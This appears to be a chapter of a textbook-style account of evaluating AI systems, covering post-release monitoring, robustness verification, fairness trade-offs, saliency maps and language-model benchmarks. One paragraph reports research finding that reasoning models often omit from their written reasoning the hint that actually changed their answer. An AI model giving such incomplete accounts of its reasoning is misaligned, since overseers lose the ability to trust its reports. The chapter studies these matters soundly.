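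An alarm is hard to interpret. Zech and colleagues' results suggest that images from almost any new hospital would set off a sensitive detector, since a network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. But the NIH network's AUC fell clearly at Mount Sinai, from 0.750 to 0.695, and not measurably in Indiana, so alarms at both would not have shown where the network was doing worse.

A detector can also fail to raise an alarm when it should. If vaping injuries replace some pneumonias and look the same, the correct diagnosis changes for some images, but a detector that uses only the images cannot pick this up. Detectors are therefore useful for deciding when to check performance, but somebody still has to check it against the patients' real diagnoses.

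### Monitoring after release

Monitoring measures performance on the patients the system serves, so it can detect shifts that nobody predicted. The history of the sepsis model shows that monitoring can also lead to improvements. Outside validations found that the first version performed poorly, and the second version addressed several of their criticisms and did better at all four health systems. But monitoring helps patients only if someone acts on the results. Epic took four years to release the second version, and in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

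The system can also distort the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had failing organs and a suspected infection. They treated an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection, and an alert prompts the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. The patient now counts as a sepsis case, so the false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

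Wong and colleagues checked for this. Sepsis was no more common in their records than before the new version, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so a large distortion is unlikely. They also tested whether the model gave a high score before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a related blood test. On this test, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. They did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

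The X-ray system would be easier to monitor, because the radiologist reads every image. But radiologists who see the flag first may let it influence their reading, as the assessors in Brescia feared. The hospital could hide the flag from the radiologist for a random sample of images, then compare it with the radiologist's reading. Before relying on the system, the hospital could also run it silently for a few months, with nobody seeing the flags. This would show how the system performs on the hospital's own patients and which threshold suits them, without exposing them to its mistakes. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

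Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, criticize the fact that AI is still assessed almost entirely before release. They contrast this with aviation, where incidents must be reported, and with medicines, where authorities track side effects after approval. They have a reason to stress this gap because they want independent certification to fill it, but they are right that the United States has no general duty to monitor AI-based systems in use. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents once its postponed duties apply. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

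## Tests of a single property: robustness, fairness and explanations

Monitoring reveals a fault only after it has occurred in use. A developer can look for some faults earlier by testing one property of the learned component at a time. Robustness tests check whether small changes to an input alter the output. Fairness tests compare a model's errors between groups of people, and explanation methods show which parts of an input influenced the output. Most of these methods use exact definitions, so one can work out precisely what a good result means for a hospital.

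### Proving that small changes don't matter

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so slightly that a person would barely notice, but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. A component is *locally robust* at an image $x$ if no small change to that image alters its answer. For the X-ray component with threshold $t$, this means that

$$f_\theta(x')\ge t \iff f_\theta(x)\ge t \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

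where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, which allows each pixel to become up to 8 steps lighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The metamorphic test that brightened every pixel by 5 steps tried only one such change. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, and 17 options for each give about $10^{3780}$ pictures. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have written programs called verifiers, which work roughly like this:

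1. The user gives a range for each pixel and states the required output.
2. The verifier searches for a counterexample, usually by shifting the pixels in whichever direction moves the score towards the threshold. If it finds one, the component is not robust at this image.
3. Otherwise, it calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take. It uses these limits to calculate limits for the next layer, and so on up to the score.
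4. If even the worst possible score gives the required answer, the proof is complete.
5. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the calculation until it has settled them all or runs out of time.

The four-neuron network that missed a pneumonia behind the heart is small enough to verify by hand. The missed image had cloudiness $u=0.1$ in the open part of the lungs and $v=0.9$ behind the heart. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $u$ lies between 0 and 0.2 and $v$ between 0.8 and 1. Neurons $n_1$ and $n_4$ are then always zero, while $n_2$ and $n_3$ lie between 0.3 and 0.5. The score $s=n_1-n_2+0.2\,(n_3-n_4)$ therefore lies between $-0.5+0.06=-0.44$ and $-0.3+0.1=-0.20$. Because the score is always below zero, the network gives the same wrong answer for every image in the range, which makes it provably robust at this image.

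The fifth step is necessary because the limits can be too pessimistic. If a later layer added $n_1$ and $n_2$ together, and $u$ could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, each neuron could reach 0.2 and the simple calculation would give an upper limit of 0.4 for the sum. But $n_1$ is positive only when $u$ is above 0.5, and $n_2$ only when $u$ is below 0.5, so splitting the range at 0.5 gives the true maximum of 0.2. A large network may need an enormous number of such splits.

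### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108.

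The winner's results varied a lot between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
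| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allowed a change to only one of its 150,528 inputs. The transformers are tiny, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier, but the winner still left 77 problems unsolved. The winner proved none of the traffic sign problems and found counterexamples to most of them, although two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. Some of the teams that proposed problems also deliberately left out easy ones, so the 94% doesn't measure how often a typical network is robust.

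Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody found a counterexample, but ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong or unsupported, so it's hard to know how far to trust this result. Some of the problems had known answers, which helps to catch such errors, and the organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

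One set of problems came from six networks that their developer had trained to be provably robust. The developer trained two of them to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The better of these two classified 57.19% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 35.49%. That leaves 2,170 correctly classified pictures without a proof. The verifier ran out of time on at most 134 of these, so for more than 2,000 pictures, a change too small to matter to a person can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

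### What a robustness proof leaves open

A proof covers one image and the changes within $\varepsilon$ of it. Even if the X-ray component passes on 10,000 archived images, the next patient's image still needs its own proof. The hospital could run the verifier on each new image, but it would learn only that the answer is stable. If the component learned from its labels to overlook pneumonia behind the heart, it may give the same wrong answer for every image within $\varepsilon$ and so pass the test.

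Changes in X-ray images can easily fall outside the proven range. If a new machine makes every image 20 steps brighter, every pixel changes by more than twice what $\varepsilon=8/255$ allows. If a patient stands a centimetre further to the left, many pixels along the edges of the ribs change by far more than 8 steps. When Mount Sinai's archive reversed black and white, some pixels changed by as much as 255 steps. The component may handle all these images well, but the proof is not evidence that it will.

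A larger $\varepsilon$ would not solve this, because some small changes should alter the answer. Early pneumonia may appear as a faint shadow that differs from healthy lung by only 6 brightness steps. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, the healthy and diseased images are within range of each other, so a component that is robust at both must give them the same answer and be wrong about one.

Verification isn't limited to changes in brightness. One competition problem set used a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six of the verifiers solved all 72 problems. Another covered movements of a camera in a room, and the winning verifier proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the camera moved by only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turned by 0.00025 degrees. To verify the X-ray component for a new machine, somebody would first have to describe mathematically how that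 machine changes an image, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

### Measuring fairness between groups

McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that fairness has the best-developed measures of the seven European requirements. Most of them compare simple rates between groups. Three of these rates matter here:

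- The positive predictive value, $PPV$, is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia.
- The false-negative rate, $FNR$, is the share of pneumonia patients whom the system misses.
- The false-positive rate, $FPR$, is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it flags.

A hospital might reasonably want all three to be equal for every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it usually can't have this. Let $p$ be the prevalence of pneumonia in a group of $N$ patients. The system correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$ of them and falsely flags $FPR\,(1-p)N$. By the definition of $PPV$, there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false flags for every correct one, so

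$$FPR\,(1-p)N=\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\,(1-FNR)\,pN$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-p)N$ gives

$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ but a different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, suppose half of the patients from care homes have pneumonia, compared with a fifth of the others. In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the system misses 20% of pneumonia cases.

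| | Care-home residents | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With pneumonia | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| Without pneumonia | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A care-home resident without pneumonia is four times as likely to be flagged as another patient without it. To lower the residents' false-flag rate to 5% while keeping the same miss rate, the developer would have to cut false flags among residents from 100 to 25. Then 400 of the residents' 425 flags (94%) would be correct, and a flag would indicate a different probability of pneumonia for residents than for other patients.

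The same conflict exists for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that among people with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% of each group have the condition. The other two are that people with the condition get the same average score in each group, and that people without it do too. Call these averages $b$ and $a$. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of people with the condition, so

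$$p=p\,b+(1-p)\,a \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{a}{1-b}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both groups, the prevalence must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect ($a=0$ and $b=1$). Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this applies to people who assign risk scores as much as to algorithms.

### A choice that engineers can't make alone

Researchers derived these results during a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as their white counterparts. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants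 and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The formula also shows how much of the gap is due to the difference in prevalence. The first factor is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so with equal predictive values and equal miss rates, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance while keeping the predictive values equal, but a different design might have divided it differently between false positives and misses.

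Which imbalance to accept depends on what happens to people after a wrong prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter for detention, where an error means locking up someone who would not have offended. Calibration matters for a clinical score that a physician reads with a single threshold in mind. The X-ray system fits the first and third cases, because it determines which patients the radiologist looks at early, and the emergency physician also reads its flag. Patients who wait too long may care most about missed cases, while the physician needs the flag to mean the same thing for everyone. No calculation can settle whose interest comes first, because fairness is, as Chouldechova puts it, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical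 one".

Errors in the labels also distort these measurements. Courts usually record whether police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. If police watch one group more closely, that group's measured prevalence will be too high, which changes every rate in the formula. If radiologists overlook more pneumonias in women, a component that copies them may appear to miss equally few pneumonias in both sexes.

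Even if the labels are correct, a test shows only that the chosen rates are similar for the chosen groups, to within chance. Suppose the test includes 100 women and 100 men with pneumonia, and the system's true miss rate is 10% for both groups. Chance alone could produce a difference of 8 percentage points. The test could also fail to detect a real difference of that size.

### Replies to the impossibility results

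Some researchers accept the mathematics but doubt that it matters much in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy seemingly incompatible measures if small differences are acceptable. This is convincing in some cases, but Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if the prevalences are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. For example, with a $PPV$ of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, groups with a prevalence of 20% and 18% have false-positive rates of 5.0% and 4.4%, a difference few people would object to. With a $PPV$ of 98% and a miss rate of 2%, the care-home residents and the other patients would have rates of 2.0% and 0.5%. In the original example, the rates are 20% and 5%, and that difference is too large to call small.

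A second reply is that most of the measures aren't requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that everybody receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the number on each coin and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land heads at the marked rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

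| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Heads that the algorithm misses | 10% | 40% |
| Tails that it wrongly predicts as heads | 30% | 40% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the coins, so it treats nobody unfairly. Yet it satisfies only one of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, calibration within groups, even though the prevalence is equal across the rooms. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, but accepts that violating them may be evidence that something is wrong.

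The argument is valid, but it has limited use for an assessor. A response summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds that the argument doesn't apply to most machine learning systems in use today. Hedden's coins are labelled with their true probabilities, but no X-ray is labelled with the true probability of pneumonia. If a real component misses far more pneumonias in one group, that group's cases may be harder, as in room B, or the training data may have included too few of them. An assessor can't tell which from the rates alone, but too little training data is a fault that the developer can fix.

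In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects to the common claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Suppose 100 women get a score of 0.3 and 30 of them have pneumonia, as calibration requires. If 18 of the 40 women X-rayed in bed have it, but only 12 of the 60 who could stand, then the same score corresponds to a 45% risk in the first group and a 20% risk in the second. A physician therefore can't tell from calibration by sex how to read an individual patient's score.

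*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that prevalence is fixed. It shows that equal error rates and equal predictive values can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. This could matter for tax audits or loans, where people have some control over whether they comply or repay. It doesn't help with pneumonia, because patients don't choose whether they have it.

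Perhaps the most useful reply for developers comes from Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They treat unfairness as a matter of degree and add up three kinds: miscalibration within groups, unequal scores for people with the condition, and unequal scores for people without it. If the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, the weighted total is

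$$\text{MSE}\times\big(P(\text{group 1}\mid\text{condition})-P(\text{group 1}\mid\text{no condition})\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. In the hospital example, care-home residents make up 500 of the 700 patients with pneumonia and 500 of the 1,300 without it, so the second factor is about 0.33. The developer can't change that factor but can reduce the total by making the scores more accurate. If the mean squared error falls from 0.12 to 0.06, the total falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

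However, the three kinds can have opposite signs and cancel out, so a small total may hide two large injustices. A hospital would still have to look at each kind separately. A longer list of measures does not remove the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

### Pictures of what a network relied on

A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's output. For the simplest kind, a computer uses the same mathematics as in training, but it keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the score:

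$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The software then colours the pixels with the highest values. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation for a late layer of the network, which gives a smoother but coarser map.

In the four-neuron network, a small change in $u$ affects the score five times as much as the same change in $v$. A radiologist who compared these two effects would notice that the network almost ignores the area behind the heart. So an explanation can reveal a fault, at least when there are only two inputs and the reader knows how they should compare. A real X-ray has perhaps a million pixels, and an explanation that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the network responded to pneumonia or to something else in the same place.

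In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend at all on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so its maps should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

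Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any learning. They looked convincing because people expect a good explanation to outline the object.

A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing proves little. Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can also score well on the test. They added that a partly randomised network still preserves much information about the image, so even a good map may keep some of its original form. At best, a pass means that the map depends on the learned parameters. It doesn't establish that the highlighted area caused the answer, or that a physician who sees the map will notice when the answer is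 wrong.

### Do explanations help people notice faults?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The AI predictions came from either a reasonably accurate model or a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

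| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. The clinicians had little training with such maps, so practice might help, but most physicians who use the X-ray system at night won't have much training either.

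*Care to Explain?* (2024), a study of 220 physicians by Drew Prinster and colleagues, compared AI explanations that marked an area of a chest X-ray with explanations that showed similar images from past cases. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with marked areas and 26.1% with similar images. Compared with similar images, marked areas helped physicians accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

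Language models can explain themselves in words that a reader can follow, but a plausible explanation may leave out the actual reason for an answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

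### When improving one property worsens another

Several of these properties also trade off against each other. The clearest figures are for the networks in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues list results for two sizes of CIFAR-10 network, each trained once for $\varepsilon=2/255$ and once for $\varepsilon=8/255$.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Correct answers | Correct and provably robust | Out of time |
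|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Training the standard network to withstand larger changes lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Ordinary networks, trained without regard to provable robustness, classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly. A hospital that required provable robustness to 8/255 might therefore get a component that misses many more cases of pneumonia in the unaltered images it receives every day.

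The difference between the first two rows is less clear. The wide network is slightly more accurate and seems less robust, but the verifier ran out of time on it more than twice as often. If all the undecided pictures were robust, its share of robust pictures would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be harder to verify but no less robust.

Elzayn and Goldin measured conflicts between kinds of fairness in the COMPAS data. They trained a model with a penalty for giving the two racial groups different average scores among people who did reoffend. Increasing the penalty reduced this difference, but it also increased miscalibration and lowered accuracy, so total unfairness rose. Standard software for correcting bias also tended to reduce one measure of unfairness while increasing another.

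Accuracy and fairness can improve together. When Elzayn and Goldin gave their models more information about each defendant, accuracy improved and total unfairness fell. A developer who collects more images of pneumonia behind the heart may also improve both, if one group has more of those cases. Accuracy and fairness are most likely to conflict when the developer has no new information and can only redistribute the errors.

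### Results with a stated scope

These tools work best when someone can state the required behaviour in the terms the tool uses. ACAS Xu, the collision warning system, receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Experts could therefore write down safety properties, for example that within certain distances and speeds the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching head-on. When researchers first checked the ten properties in 2017, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The counterexamples are as valuable as the proofs because each gives engineers a precise situation in which a network breaks a rule.

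Fairness measures are also good at exposing specific gaps. If the X-ray system misses 8% of pneumonias in men and 25% in women, with several hundred cases in each group, the developer can investigate without first settling the philosophical disagreement about which measure is right. Saliency maps can also help developers find problems. Zech and colleagues, for example, used heat maps to see that their network was responding to the metal token beside the patient.

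A hospital can use a result like "no change of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel alters the flag on 1,900 of these 2,000 images". It can check whether the images came from its own machines and compare the 2-step limit with the noise those machines produce. It cannot make either check from a brochure that describes the system as robust, fair and explainable.

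## Benchmarks for language models and evidence from behaviour

Companies that sell language models usually cite benchmark scores to support claims that their models are "robust" or "fair". A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so a buyer can compare dozens of models without running any of them. Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot that advises people with a cough or fever on whether to come in. The hospital will probably see benchmark scores long before it sees a test on its own patients, so it needs to know where those scores come from.

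### From the AI Act to a score of 0.84

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, turned the EU's AI Act into a set of benchmarks for language models. They worked roughly like this:

1. They started with six ethical principles in the Act, which match the requirements in the European guidelines except for accountability.
2. They looked for legal duties under each principle and translated them into 18 technical requirements.
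3. They connected 12 of these to benchmarks, most of which already existed.
4. They converted every result to a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better.
5. They averaged the benchmarks under each requirement, then the requirements under each principle, and finally the principles.

One rule requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. To test models against it, Guldimann and colleagues created 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, in which the model should deny being human. The score is the share of correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, scored 0.97 (72 of 74), while Yi-34B Chat scored 0.36.

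A chatbot could get full marks on this test and still break the rule, because patients who don't think to ask might never find out. One with a poor score could comply if the hospital put a clear notice above the chat window. The score is also imprecise. Even if the 74 questions were a random sample of such questions, a chatbot that fails two could have a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

GPT-4 Turbo's other scores combine like this:

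| Principle | Requirements and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None for the model itself | Left out |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness 0.90, resistance to cyberattacks 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | Copyright 1.00, user privacy 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | Capabilities 0.89, interpretability 0.98, disclosure of AI 0.97, traceability 0 | 0.71 |
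| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias 0.86, absence of discrimination 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Harmful content 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Overall** | | **0.84** |

(Guldimann and colleagues copied some of GPT-4 Turbo's results from published evaluations and could not run every benchmark on it.)

Some of these scores measure less than their names suggest. Every model got full marks for user privacy because the benchmark failed to detect memorised personal data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the benchmark. Without the privacy principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would be 0.80. The interpretability score measures calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is useful to know, but a physician couldn't learn from it why the chatbot sent a patient home.

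Averaging also allows a good result to make up for a failure. All 12 models scored zero for traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise generated text. The Act doesn't let a provider make up for a missing watermark with less toxic text. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, and they stress that their suite is not an official audit. The suite's advantage is that it's exact, so a critic can read the 74 scenarios and point out what is missing, which is much harder with a phrase like "appropriate traceability".

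### The same requirements in a bank

The most recent results come from the French bank BNP Paribas. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard that helps the bank's staff review language models against COMPL-AI's requirements. They tested four small open models on five requirements, and the dashboard combined four of these into a "Trust Factor" out of 100:

$$T = 100\,(0.35\,C + 0.25\,H + 0.20\,P + 0.20\,R)$$

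Here $C$ is resistance to cyberattacks, $H$ is the avoidance of harmful content, $P$ is privacy and $R$ is robustness.

| Model | C | H | P | R | Trust Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 58.9 |

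Every model received the same scores on the last two requirements. The software measured privacy on 230 synthetic bank documents, without involving the models. For robustness, it used a simpler substitute check because the models' setup didn't provide the probabilities that the normal test needs. These two scores contribute 34.6 points, more than half of Mistral's total.

The order of the models depends on the weights. Mistral comes first despite having the lowest score for harmful content. If the weights of $C$ and $H$ were swapped, Llama and Gemma would lead with 70.2 each and Mistral would have 67.9. Llama and Gemma would also move into the dashboard's top band, which starts at 70.

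Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge all this. They call the thresholds policy choices and the Trust Factor a summary rather than a verdict, and the dashboard marks the substitute check. The dashboard also helped people read the results in a trial with ten of the bank's staff, mostly AI researchers, who answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with it and 27 of 60 with the raw files. But only three of the ten correctly counted the tests included in the evaluation when using the dashboard, compared with seven when using the raw files. That difference could be due to chance, but condensing many results into a few scores could plausibly have this side effect.

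### Construct validity

COMPL-AI's privacy and interpretability scores lack construct validity, which is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. The model solves word problems and gets a point for each final answer that exactly matches the reference answer. Bean and colleagues consider this a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they are more cautious about claims that a high score shows logical reasoning in general.

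How developers choose a benchmark's questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without a calculator, for which the writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it performs on larger numbers. A hospital that tested a model with medical examination questions would face the same problem, because those questions describe patients in clear medical language that patients themselves rarely use.

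Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the concept | 78.2% |
| The definition is widely agreed, where there is one | 52.2% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
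| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

The lack of statistics is perhaps the easiest of these to fix. If one model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a table of scores without margins of error makes the first model look better. A contested definition is harder to fix. Bean and colleagues mention "harmlessness" as an example, and no statistical method can determine what should count as harmless advice.

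The review's exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. But even if the true share of papers with statistical tests were twice the reported share, most papers would still have none.

### Safety or general capability?

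A benchmark with a clear definition and sensible questions may still mostly measure something other than what it is meant to. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks measure how capable a model is in general. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 70% of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely this score matched the models' ranking on each safety benchmark, where higher results always meant safer behaviour.

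| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

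For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. A company that trains a larger model can therefore expect a better score on ETHICS without working on ethics, and may advertise the increase as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, which a fraudster can also do. More capable models did worse on MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy, which test how models tend to behave.

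The scoring rule alone can make a difference. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores

$$0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09$$

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Lower scores are better, and a more accurate model can score better even when both are perfectly calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the other measure of calibration.

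A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to the hospital. A chatbot that knows more medicine will probably give less dangerous advice, and patients benefit whether or not the improvement came from safety research. The models in the study also ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise correlations, so they could be much lower among models of similar size. The study does show that a buyer shouldn't treat a high TruthfulQA score as separate evidence of honesty when the model also has high scores for knowledge.

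Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and that benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Among benchmarks for bias, and among those for refusal of harmful requests, correlations were often close to zero or negative.

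This could mean that the benchmarks are poor, or that a word like "bias" covers several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can't show which explanation is right. In either case, a model that does well on one bias benchmark may do badly on another.

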